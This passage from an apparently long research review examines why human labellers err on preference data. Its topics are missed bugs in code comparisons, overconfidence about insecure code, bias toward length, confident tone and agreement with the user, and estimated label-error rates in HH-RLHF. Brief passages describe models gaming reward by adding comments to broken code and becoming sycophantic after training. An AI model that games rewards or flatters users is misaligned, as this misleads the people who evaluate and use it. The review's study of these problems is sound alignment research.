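| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 74.9% | 78% |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 59.7% | 87% |

Developers rarely chose the vulnerable program, although the security score makes it look as if they did so four times in ten. When they saw a difference in security, they were usually right, but they saw none in almost three quarters of the pairs. These ties are still mistakes if the analyser is right, because one program had a weakness and the other didn't. If the developers had been forced to choose, they would presumably have guessed, and about 40% of the resulting labels would have been wrong. If they had instead chosen based on something unrelated to security, such as tidier formatting, the errors would have been systematic.

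Efficiency has the fewest ties and by far the most wrong verdicts, possibly because people can see differences that seem relevant to speed, such as an extra loop, and overestimate what these reveal. Liu and colleagues show a model making this kind of mistake. It preferred a handwritten loop for counting characters to Python's built-in `count`, which runs in optimised C code and is faster. A developer who didn't know how Python implements `count` could easily make the same choice.

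The developers' confidence ratings were little help in spotting these mistakes. They could rate their confidence as low, high or very high, and nobody chose low on any criterion. For security, 80.8% of the answers came with high confidence and 19.2% with very high confidence, compared with 11.3% very high for efficiency. A developer who finds nothing wrong with either program may feel quite sure that they are equally secure. A dataset that kept only confident labels would therefore keep most of these mistakes.

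A majority vote doesn't help when all the labellers lack the same knowledge. In one security comparison, all three developers preferred the unsafe program. It looked up a running process by passing the process number in a command to `os.popen`, which hands the whole command to the system's command interpreter, so someone who can choose the "number" can add a command of their own. The other program used `subprocess.run` in a way that treats the same input as plain text.

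The security labels are also the least certain of the three kinds, because a static analyser only detects a pattern in the code, which is weaker evidence than a successful attack. One pair compares the old hashing method SHA-1 with the safer SHA-256. SHA-1 is a bad choice for protecting a signature but can still detect accidental damage to a file, so a developer who calls the two equal might have a harmless use in mind. A related problem was that some of the original task descriptions asked for the insecure method by name, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the descriptions.

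In other respects the benchmark probably makes the task too easy. The correctness pairs are mostly short exercises with a clear winner. Liu and colleagues also removed comments from the code by default, so the developers probably didn't face anything like B's reassuring description. Their only test of comments used models they had trained to compare code. Restoring the comments lowered accuracy on correctness from 63.0% to 59.1% for one model and from 59.5% to 53.3% for another, but changed accuracy on efficiency and security by less than two percentage points. Training the models on commented code as well lowered their average accuracy across the three criteria by four to five points, although one model became slightly better on correctness. Liu and colleagues suspect that good-looking comments make faulty code more convincing, but their test cannot establish whether comments affect people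 in the same way.

The best 2024 language model on correctness, Llama-3.1-405B, scored 68.9%, 16 points below the developers, and small models did little better than chance. On security, several models beat the developers with scores above 95%, and Mistral Large 2 reached 99.5%. The best efficiency score was 81.2%, six points above the developers. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the developers' lead on correctness is now mainly of historical interest. The security result is still informative about people. Many of the pairs depend on well-known warning signs such as `exec`, another Python command that runs arbitrary text, and even models that were poor at following a program's logic could recognise them. So the developers probably lacked specific knowledge, and a short list of risky functions might have helped them more than extra time.

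### Reading code and running it

Some developers in CodePrefBench tested programs by hand, and Liu and colleagues think this partly explains the developers' greater confidence about correctness. But CodePrefBench doesn't compare developers who ran the code with those who only read it. Gong and colleagues make this comparison more directly, although for a slightly different task. In their dataset, a labeller sees one search query and one Python function and decides whether the function does everything the query asks for.

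Three Python developers with three to five years of professional experience labelled 1,000 of these items after writing and running test programs. The majority verdict became the gold label, and the developers discussed cases on which they had disagreed. Python experts who worked without test programs matched these gold labels 89.1% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.6 points. They also agreed less with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.60, compared with 0.82 for the developers who used tests.

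The experts without tests spent about 8 minutes on each item, almost the same as Liu and colleagues' developers. With tests, experts spent 34 minutes on an item, and over an hour on complex functions. At 34 minutes each, checking all 412,080 items in the dataset would take about 234,000 hours. A fixed budget therefore buys roughly four labels from reading for every label from testing, and the four readers may all miss the same bug.

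The 89.1% figure is not directly comparable with the 84.9% from CodePrefBench, because accuracy in a yes-or-no task depends on how many items really match. If matches were rare, a labeller who always said no would do well. The gold labels also come from tests, which gives an advantage to any method that uses tests, and some of the labels are wrong. Gong and colleagues built an automatic system that writes and runs tests, then examined a sample of its apparent mistakes. They attributed 30% of these to errors in the human gold label, for instance because matching keywords had misled the developers.

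That system also gives some indication of how well running code mentally can replace actually running it. Its language model, DeepSeek-V3, matched the gold labels 88.3% of the time on its own. Accuracy was 85.2% when the system wrote a test program but didn't run it, 85.3% when the model predicted the test's output, and 85.4% when the system ran the tests without fixing any technical problems. It rose to 93.9% only when the system could also repair failed runs, mainly by installing missing software. An expert may well simulate a short function more reliably than DeepSeek-V3 did, but repairing failed runs probably matters for labellers too. A button that runs the code is not much use if the program stops because a library is missing, and a labeller in a hurry could mistake that failure for a fault in the answer.

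### Confidence in insecure code

Other experiments tested whether people notice security problems in code they have just written, sometimes with a model's help. The participants knew what the code was for and had worked through it line by line, which gave them some advantages over a labeller seeing it for the first time. But people may be more inclined to trust their own work.

For *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, a series of security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three could use Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 worked without it. On every task analysed, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure on average than the others did, even though their answers were often less secure. In a task about adding a student to a database, 36% of those with the assistant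 and 7% of those without it wrote code open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary input field.

Some participants tested their code, and it passed despite having faults. One tested a signing function from the assistant, then submitted it with a security flaw. Another tested a C function that adds commas to numbers but reserved too little memory for the result. Both participants' tests missed these faults because they only checked whether the code did its job. Participants with insecure answers also trusted the assistant more. In a task about restricting access to files, their average trust was 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers.

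Codex is long obsolete and the group without it was small, but professionals using a newer assistant were not much better at recognising insecure code. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 44 professional developers to write two Java programs, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. All 44 programs for this task connected successfully, but none was fully secure. For example, none checked that the security certificate belonged to the intended server, so an attacker could have presented another server's certificate.

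The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, yet only four of the 44 disagreed when asked whether they had solved this task securely. Copilot had no significant effect on these self-assessments, so the overconfidence that Perry and colleagues observed doesn't depend on having an assistant. As with the median function, every ordinary run of the secure connection succeeds. To find the fault, a labeller would have to know which check is missing, and missing lines are harder to notice than wrong ones.

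### What agreement on code can hide

Most preference datasets have no tests to check the labels against, so their creators report how well the labellers agree. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from Nvidia with 8,857 comparisons of answers about code. Its code labellers needed work experience in software engineering. They could search the internet but not use language models. Three to five of them judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). For the code comparisons, weighted Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large gaps more than small ones, was 0.897 out of 1.

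That is very high, but it describes only the labels that remained after filtering. For each pair, the team kept the three labels closest to one another. It dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart, since this suggested that the task was too subjective or that labellers had missed something important. Suppose five labellers compare the median functions, with A shown first. Three of them only read the code and prefer B, giving scores of 1, 1 and 2. The other two try a list of even length and give −3. The procedure discards the scores of the two labellers who found the bug, and the dataset records a slight preference for B with good agreement. If there had been only three labellers, with scores of 1, 1 and −3, the procedure would have dropped the pair.

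This kind of filtering may still improve a dataset on average, because a lone dissenter is often careless. But it makes the agreement rate a poor guide to how many bugs the labellers missed. The instructions also asked the code labellers to consider whether an answer had enough comments and followed an established coding style, so B's comments count in its favour, though presumably not enough to outweigh a wrong result. Length adds to the difficulty, since the average answer about code, including explanations, has 2,101 characters, more than ten times as many as answer A.

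Without such filtering, experts agree much less. For *CR-Bench-v2*, a 2026 benchmark for AI systems that review code, three experts sorted 60 review comments into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise. Pairs of them agreed on between 48% and 75% of the comments. Each comment already pointed to a suspected problem, so the experts only had to classify it. A labeller with two new programs has to find the problem first, and OpenAI's contractors missed bugs that others had deliberately inserted into code. Running the programs doesn't remove all disagreement, since two experts who did so for *BigCodeArena* (2025) chose the same answer in 83.2% of cases.

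Experts can agree more closely on which code is hard to understand. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026), experts ranked eight short pieces of code by difficulty over several rounds. Their agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.74 in the first round to 0.93 in the last. The procedure is designed to bring people's answers together, so the first figure, which is still fairly high, better reflects their independent views. This suggests that a team could pick out the hardest comparisons in advance and spend the 34 minutes on those, although code that looks easy, like answer B, can also be wrong.

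### Where disagreement is a matter of taste

Labellers would still disagree about some code even if they all had complete information. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, tried to isolate this kind of disagreement. They collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs meant to solve the same problem equally correctly but differing in one respect: the amount of commenting, the division into separate functions, the computational complexity or the readability. They hired 73 experts with a degree in computer science and a background in software engineering. Each expert first had to pass a test on recognising such differences, and during the task a note explained how the two programs differed. So when the experts disagreed, it was probably not because some of them had missed the difference.

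Three experts rated each pair from 0, a strong preference for the first program, to 5, a strong preference for the second. Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average. The gap was smallest for readability, at 1.49, and largest for commenting, at 1.93. Two people who picked numbers from this scale at random would differ by 1.94 points on average, so one expert's rating for commenting is almost no help in predicting another's. A developer who "corrected" such disagreements would only be replacing one person's taste with another's.

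It is hard to ensure that a pair differs only in taste. One of Mokhova and colleagues' examples is a Fibonacci function in two versions, one with few comments and one with many. The three experts rated the pair 5, 1 and 1. Both versions crash if the input is 0. This shared bug gives no reason to prefer either version, so the ratings can still reflect taste. But if the person or model adding the comments had also fixed the bug, the same ratings would have contained an error that nobody was checking for.

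Disagreements about computational complexity are harder to classify as preference or error than disagreements about commenting. A program that takes far more steps on long inputs is worse for a user with long inputs, regardless of taste. Mokhova and colleagues examined disagreements between the experts and GPT-5 and found that some judgements were based on typical inputs and others on the worst case. An expert may give the slower program the same rating whether they prefer it because it is easier to maintain or have mistakenly judged it to be fast enough.

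## What labellers rely on when they cannot check

Most labellers who can't tell which of two answers is right will probably pick the one that looks better because it is longer, tidier or more confident, rather than choosing at random. This is often a sensible guess, but it can harm a dataset more than careless labelling does.

Suppose a labeller compares 100 pairs of answers, each with one right answer, and the longer answer is right half the time. They judge 60 pairs correctly and cannot check the other 40. They will make about 20 errors on those 40 whether they toss a coin or always choose the longer answer. But with a coin they choose the longer answer in about 50 of the 100 pairs, and if they always choose the longer answer when they cannot check, that rises to about 70. Other labellers with the same habit make the same errors, and a reward model trained on their labels learns to score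 longer answers higher.

In psychology's lens model, people infer a quality they cannot observe directly, such as accuracy, from visible cues. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) applies the lens model to AI answers. The labeller in Lang and colleagues' model similarly infers hidden events from a log.

A cue can also have value of its own. A clear explanation helps the user, so a labeller who prefers it hasn't necessarily made an error. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a paper about reward models, proposes that length may count for something but should not by itself make a wrong answer beat a right one. Likewise, a labeller's preference for a cue leads to a label error when it outweighs a fault the labeller would have cared about more.

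### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that changed the style. One instruction told the models to sound cautious and uncertain, and another told them to sound authoritative and persuasive. Paid labellers then marked whether each answer contained various faults, including factual errors, which they were supposed to check on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares with factual errors were as follows:

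| Style instruction | Labellers found errors in | Researchers found errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

For every ten answers that the researchers would have marked as wrong, labellers marked about six if the tone was cautious, two if it was ordinary and one if it was assertive. The exact ratios are uncertain because the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style and acknowledge that their own judgements may be biased. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may have made their errors easier to find. But the labellers' mistakes are clearly errors rather than differences of taste, because the question was whether an answer contained a false statement, which doesn't depend on its tone.

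A separate group scored the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5, and these scores had a correlation of 0.68 with a third group's ratings of assertiveness. This result is harder to interpret. People may overrate confident answers, but good answers may also deserve more confidence, or seem more confident because people like them.

Asking about accuracy separately doesn't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed labellers an answer to a different prompt. Labellers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression of the answer seems to have influenced their judgement of the facts.

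Confident wording and length can also make people trust an answer more. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people were less confident in a model's answer when its explanation included "I am not sure" than when it expressed moderate or high confidence. Longer explanations also increased people's confidence but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

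*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined existing preference datasets and found that labellers disliked hedging. They didn't favour emphatic language either, since expressions of strong certainty were slightly more common in the rejected answers. Disliking hedges can be reasonable, because a hedge adds little to an answer that is certainly right. It leads to an error when a labeller rejects a justified doubt in favour of a plain statement that is false.

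### Explanations that programmers believed

A good explanation can mislead programmers even when they can run the code. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, gave 12 programmers, 11 of them students, questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. For each question, they read a human answer and one from the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. The answers had the same formatting and appeared in random order. Participants could run code and search the web, but could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the question. Each participant got through about five questions in 20 minutes.

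All the participants tested some of the code, but they still failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of the 56 comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. However, five of the eight ChatGPT answers in the experiment were wrong, so someone choosing among them at random would also have picked mostly wrong ones, and the 77% comes from only about 20 choices.

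In interviews, seven participants said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions made them believe wrong answers. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although familiarity with the topic had no significant effect on how often people missed errors. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

Most of these choices were probably errors, because 10 of the 12 participants named correctness as a main reason for their preferences. But Kabir and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it contained any mistake, even in terminology, so a participant could reasonably have found some of the "wrong" answers more useful. Explanation is also valuable to a learner. One participant said of ChatGPT's style, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". Four participants liked its polite, structured writing and two preferred the casual human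 style, which is a difference of taste.

Taking longer may not make labellers more accurate. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged factual claims, some with help from retrieved passages or a model's explanations. The time they took had almost no correlation with their accuracy (r = 0.099). Those who had help were also overconfident when they were wrong, with an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

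### Agreement with the user

Labellers also tend to prefer answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as politeness and truthfulness, and a statistical model predicted the labellers' choices from these comparisons. The model's predictions were correct for 71.3% of new pairs. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was one of the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

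Users are often right, and then an answer should agree with them, so this result doesn't show that the labellers were wrong. To account for this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They calculated how often the preferred answer agreed with the claim more than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less. The table gives the difference in percentage points for HH-RLHF, for Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of answers, and for Community Alignment, a dataset with labellers from five countries.

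| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues studied, labellers favoured agreement much more strongly when the user made a valid factual claim than an invalid moral one, so their preference for agreement was partly justified. Chatbot Arena is the worrying exception, perhaps because the person who votes is usually the one who made the claim. But these votes may not all be label errors, since somebody who wants support in a quarrel might reject a criticism they know is fair. A developer may still not want a model to learn from that vote.

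In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, five crowdworkers chose, without looking anything up, between an answer that persuasively confirmed the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. None of them was the user who held the belief, so they had no reason to feel flattered when an answer confirmed it. They generally preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

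Here the wrong choices do look like errors, since people who want a true explanation would presumably change their minds if they knew which one was false. However, the test was unusually hard because each persuasive false answer was the one a preference model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Some of the hardest "misconceptions" are also debatable, including the claim that the Weight Watchers diet programme is sensible and long-standing.

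### Length, formatting and citations

People don't always know how much they reward length and formatting. Chen and colleagues used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people first said which qualities they valued in AI answers and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as simple text measures of the surveyed qualities, such as factuality. Part of the association with length reflected real preferences, because people who asked for shorter answers in written comments gave length less weight. The ratings alone cannot show how often a longer answer won despite being less accurate.

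The preference for length also varies a lot. In the dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed, chosen answers were barely longer than rejected ones, averaging 956 characters against 940. Hosking and colleagues' labellers liked longer answers only until the answers became repetitive. According to *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people on an internet forum about academic life preferred shorter and less formal comments, while GPT-5.1 preferred longer and more formal ones.

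Citations give a better test of whether people mistake a cue for quality, because a researcher can check whether a source supports the claim. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes on answers from models that can search the web, and estimated how strongly different kinds of citation were associated with winning. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so users rewarded both almost equally. An irrelevant citation is of little use to a reader, so this preference probably includes many errors.

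On *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, users clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. Length also influenced them less, with a coefficient of 0.141, compared with 0.25 in Chatbot Arena and 0.33 in Search Arena. So people can rely less on these cues in some settings, although the platforms differ in too many ways to say exactly why.

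Some cues are outside the text of the answer. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for comparing models, warns that people may think a faster answer is more reliable. It treats many such effects as tendencies of human judgement rather than labelling errors, but they can still cause label errors, for example if a voter prefers a false answer because it arrived quickly.

### When the cues stop tracking quality

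These cues often do indicate quality. A programmer who writes helpful comments has probably taken some care over the code as well. Suppose the longer answer is right in 65% of the 40 pairs the labeller cannot check. A labeller who always chooses it makes 14 errors, while one who tosses a coin makes 20 on average. All 14 errors favour the longer answer, but a developer could still reasonably prefer these labels to random ones.

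How well a cue such as fluency predicts quality depends on who writes the answers. A person usually needs to understand a subject to explain it fluently, but a language model can write an equally fluent explanation of a wrong answer. Kabir and colleagues found mistakes in 52% of 517 ChatGPT answers, although in a larger sample ChatGPT's answers scored 13% higher than human ones on a measure of confident, influential language. Hosking and colleagues made answers more assertive with one sentence of instructions and found no fewer factual errors in them.

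Training can further weaken the relationship between good comments and correct code. If labellers reward comments, a model can raise its score by adding them to the broken median function, which is easier than fixing the function. Once right and wrong answers have equally good comments, the comments no longer help anyone choose between them. If the model writes better comments for wrong answers than for right ones, better comments become a sign that an answer is wrong.

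Training does seem to encourage such cues. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that models trained with RLHF expressed strong certainty more often than doubt, while base models and those trained only to follow instructions did the opposite. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached random confidence scores to answers and found that reward models tended to favour high scores, sometimes even on the worse answer. Models can also become too agreeable, as GPT-4o did after an update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

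Labellers who learned from human writing to trust a cue may not notice that it no longer predicts which answer is right. If the longer answer in those 40 pairs is now right 50% of the time, their errors rise from 14 to 20. But they all still choose the longer answer, so they agree with each other as often as before.

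## How many labels in existing datasets are wrong

Most preference datasets have no gold labels, so researchers can't count the errors directly. They estimate the error rate by measuring how often labellers agree with each other or how often reward models contradict the labels, or by asking people to judge a sample of the pairs again. For HH-RLHF (HH for short), Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, the figures that could be read as an error rate range from 7% to 39%.

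### What agreement between labellers implies

Suppose every pair has one right answer, and two labellers each choose it with probability $p$. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2 \quad\text{and therefore}\quad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

At the 72.6% agreement rate of OpenAI's training labellers, $p$ is 0.84, so about 16% of the labels would be wrong. (The equation has a second solution at 0.16, because two people who are usually wrong agree just as often as two who are usually right.)

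This estimate is too high if labellers make the same errors. Suppose that in 10% of pairs the better-looking answer has a hidden fault, and both labellers choose it. To reach 72.6% agreement overall, they have to agree on about 70% of the remaining pairs, so each must be right on about 81% of those. Each labeller is then right on only 73% of all pairs. Errors can also coincide because some pairs are harder than others. If both labellers are always right on 40% of pairs and each is right 65% of the time on the rest, they agree on about 73% of all pairs, but their accuracy is 79%.

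Differences of taste, by contrast, lower the agreement rate without adding errors, and so do pairs with two equally good answers. We therefore can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether the 84% is too low or too high.

For HH, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* cites an average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. If both groups were equally accurate, the formula would give an error rate of 24%. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers would be wrong 37% of the time.

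### Labels that reward models contradict

Wang and colleagues also used their ten reward models, all trained on HH, to look for suspicious labels. For each training pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaged the difference over the ten models. This average, which they call the preference strength, was negative for about 25% of the pairs, meaning that the models scored the rejected answer higher on average despite having been trained on the opposite label. This can happen because a reward model fits all the labels with one set of parameters. If most labellers preferred direct answers, the model will probably score a direct answer higher even in a pair where the labeller rejected it.

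GPT-4's judgements followed the same pattern. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 16.4% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest preference strength, 54.4% of pairs with a strength near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 strongest pairs. The team also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the training data. Models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and models trained on those tenths with the labels flipped did much better. But the validation labels come from the same dataset, so this result mainly shows that the weakest labels conflict with the rest of HH.

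*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested whether flipping such labels improves the language model itself. The researchers trained one reward model on the human labels and flipped every label it contradicted, which was 25% of HH and 20% of TL;DR, a dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They then used DPO to train one language model on the original labels and another on the labels after flipping. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each model's answers with answers from the same model before DPO. On HH, flipping raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7%. On TL;DR, the win rate rose from 59.4% to 60.2%, a difference that could easily be chance with about 4,000 test prompts.

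Xu and colleagues conclude that flipping corrected more labels than it made wrong. That may well be true for HH, but the evidence is indirect, since a model may learn more easily from labels that follow one pattern, and Claude may be biased towards the same pattern. Xu and colleagues also used the flipped labels as the ground truth for the rest of the paper. Its main result is that a mixture of model labels and 6–7% of the human labels can match full human labelling, but the "human" labels in this comparison include all those that the reward model had flipped.

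A reward model trained on HH can also learn the errors in HH. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, therefore used eight existing reward models that had scored well on RewardBench, a benchmark for such models. They counted how many of the eight preferred the answer that the labeller had chosen:

| Models that supported the label | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
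|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.78% | 8.02% | 7.11% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.23% | 30.94% | 18.66% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.59% | 38.74% | 37.16% |
| All 8 | 42.40% | 22.29% | 37.07% |

More than 25% of the labels had little or no support. If each of the eight models chose at random, one to three of them would support a label 36% of the time, and none would support it 0.4% of the time. Low support may therefore mean that the models had little basis for choosing, especially on the harmlessness pairs. Unanimous opposition is much harder to explain by chance. In one pair where no model supported the label, a user asked what to buy their dog for Christmas, and the labeller preferred an answer that suggested asking the dog to one that suggested a bed and toys.

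### Why dissent does not prove an error

Even a good reward model contradicts many correct labels. Suppose that 15 out of 100 labels are wrong, and that a reward model is right 80% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the labellers'. It will contradict 12 of the 15 wrong labels but also 17 of the 85 correct ones, so only 41% of the labels it contradicts are wrong. Flipping all 29 would raise the number of errors from 15 to 20, because this replaces the labellers' choices with those of a less accurate model. If the model were right 90% of the time, flipping the labels it contradicts would lower the number of errors to 10.

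Flipping a label only when several reward models disagree with it helps, but less than it would if the models made independent errors. Reward models often learn from the same public data, such as UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, so eight models may all make the same mistake. They also have to prefer one answer even when the choice is a matter of taste or both answers are equally bad.

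Systematic errors are a more serious problem. Suppose 90% of labellers prefer the commented median function because they don't notice that it fails on lists of even length, and 10% test it and choose the plain one. A reward model trained on these labels will probably learn to score commented code higher, so its scores will conflict with the 10% of labels that are correct. A reward model trained on other data may have the same fault, since it doesn't run the code either. Flipping the labels that conflict with the scores would remove the only evidence of the bug from the dataset.

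### Why the figures for HH differ

The highest estimate comes from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, where Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a software library that compares each label with a classifier's prediction and flags likely errors. It flagged 47.8% of the items in SHP, a dataset based on votes for Reddit comments, and 39.0% in HH. It flagged only 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 3.6% in HelpSteer, where people rate single answers, and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with labels from both people and models.

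One reason for the gap may be that Cleanlab apparently saw the answers in HH one at a time. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 items in HH, about twice the number of training pairs. But whether an answer wins depends on what the labeller compared it with, so a mediocre answer can be "chosen" in one pair and "rejected" in another without any error. Suppose answers vary evenly in quality from 0 to 1, random pairs of them meet, and the better one always wins. An answer of quality $q$ then wins with probability $q$. Someone who sees only that answer does best to predict a win if $q$ is above one half, and they will be wrong

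$$\int_0^1 \min(q,\,1-q)\,dq = \frac{1}{4}$$

of the time. So a quarter of the labels would contradict the best possible prediction even though none of them is wrong. In HelpSteer the label describes the answer itself, so the problem doesn't arise. A low figure there shows that the ratings are predictable from the text, which they would also be if labellers consistently overrated confident answers.

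The estimates for HH thus count quite different things:

| Basis | What counts as suspicious | Share of HH |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of 63% | expected errors, if independent and equally common in both groups | 24% |
| Yeh and colleagues | all eight outside models oppose the label | 7% |
| Yeh and colleagues | at least five of the eight oppose it | 26% |
| Wang and colleagues | ten models trained on HH oppose it on average | about 25% |
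| Xu and colleagues | one model trained on HH opposes it | 25% |
| Pan and colleagues | Cleanlab flags the item | 39% |

Four of the six figures are close to 25%, but this is weak evidence that a quarter of the labels are wrong. The two analyses with models trained on HH use nearly the same method, so they were likely to get similar results. Yeh and colleagues could have reported 7% or 26%, depending on how many dissenting models they required. The estimate based on agreement would change if the two groups differed in accuracy or taste.

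### Judging the same pairs again

Relabelling fits the definition of a label error most closely, because people can explain why they think a label is wrong. Yeh and colleagues sampled 40 pairs from each of their four levels of support, half for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. Three people judged each pair and gave their reasons, for a total of 480 judgements. Unlike the original labellers, they could also say that both answers were good or both were bad. As in the original collection, they had no strict definition of the better answer.

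The more reward models supported a label, the more often the new labellers did too. The labellers agreed only loosely with each other, with a Fleiss's kappa that ranged from just over 0.2 to just over 0.4, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The team sorted the problems into six sources. In the table below, the first column of figures covers pairs whose label no reward model supported and most of the new labellers also rejected. The second covers pairs in which most of them called both answers bad, and the third covers groups of pairs on which they often disagreed.

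| Source of unreliability | Label without support | Both answers bad | Labellers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Very subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both answers | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both answers | 9% | 36% | 4% |

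In one clear case of mislabelling, a user said that board games were a great idea for a date and asked what else to do. The labeller preferred an answer that suggested board games again over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. Most of the other sources of disagreement are differences of taste or ties rather than label errors.

In Yeh and colleagues' table, 64% is the share of unsupported labels that are mistakes, though they write at one point that 64% of human mistakes occur among these labels. Only 7.11% of HH labels have no support, so clear mislabelling in this group amounts to less than 5% of the dataset. Errors in the other groups would add to that. The 64% also comes from at most 40 pairs.

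Missing information is not one of the six sources of mislabelling. The mistake about board games is visible to anyone who reads both answers, so haste or a slip is a more likely cause. When the original labeller overlooked an invented fact, the label would count as wrong only if the new labellers noticed the invention, and they could easily miss it too. To measure how many errors come from missing information, researchers would have to give the original labellers the fact or test result they lacked and count how many changed their minds, which none of these studies did.

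There is even less evidence about code. HH, SHP and TL;DR consist mostly of general conversation, forum posts and summaries, and none of the estimates above is an error rate for programming answers. Software developers' accuracy against gold labels gives a better idea of how often people misjudge code, but those judgements were collected for benchmarks, and organisations that build language models may select, train and pay their labellers differently.

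Yeh and colleagues used the six sources to design a cleaning method called Source-Aware Cleaning. It flips the labels that no reward model supports. It keeps most of the pairs on which people may reasonably differ, and removes harmlessness pairs whose labels only one to three models support, because both answers in those pairs are often bad. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO once on the cleaned dataset, HH-Clean, and once on the original, and had GPT-4o compare the two models' answers to 100 prompts. The model trained on HH-Clean won or tied 77% of the time, more than with any of the ten other cleaning methods they tried. With three alternatives to DPO, the figure was between 71% and 73%.

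This suggests that the cleaning helped, at least as judged by GPT-4o, whose judgments may resemble those of reward models trained on GPT-4's labels. Test accuracy is weaker evidence. The model trained on HH-Clean predicted 83% of the preferences in its test set, compared with 72% for the model trained on the original data, but each model seems to have had its own test set, and labels are easier to predict after removing or flipping those that conflict with reward models' scores.

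### Labels without a stable preference

All of these estimates assume that the labeller had a preference to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that some had none. They borrow the idea of non-attitudes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when surveyed again on the same political question. People without an opinion may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In other cases they form a preference on the spot that depends on whatever they happen to be thinking about.

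PRISM, in which people rated answers on a scale from 1 to 100, offers a small test because some participants rated exactly the same answer more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person's ratings of the same answer differed by at least 15 points, and sorted them by the likely cause:

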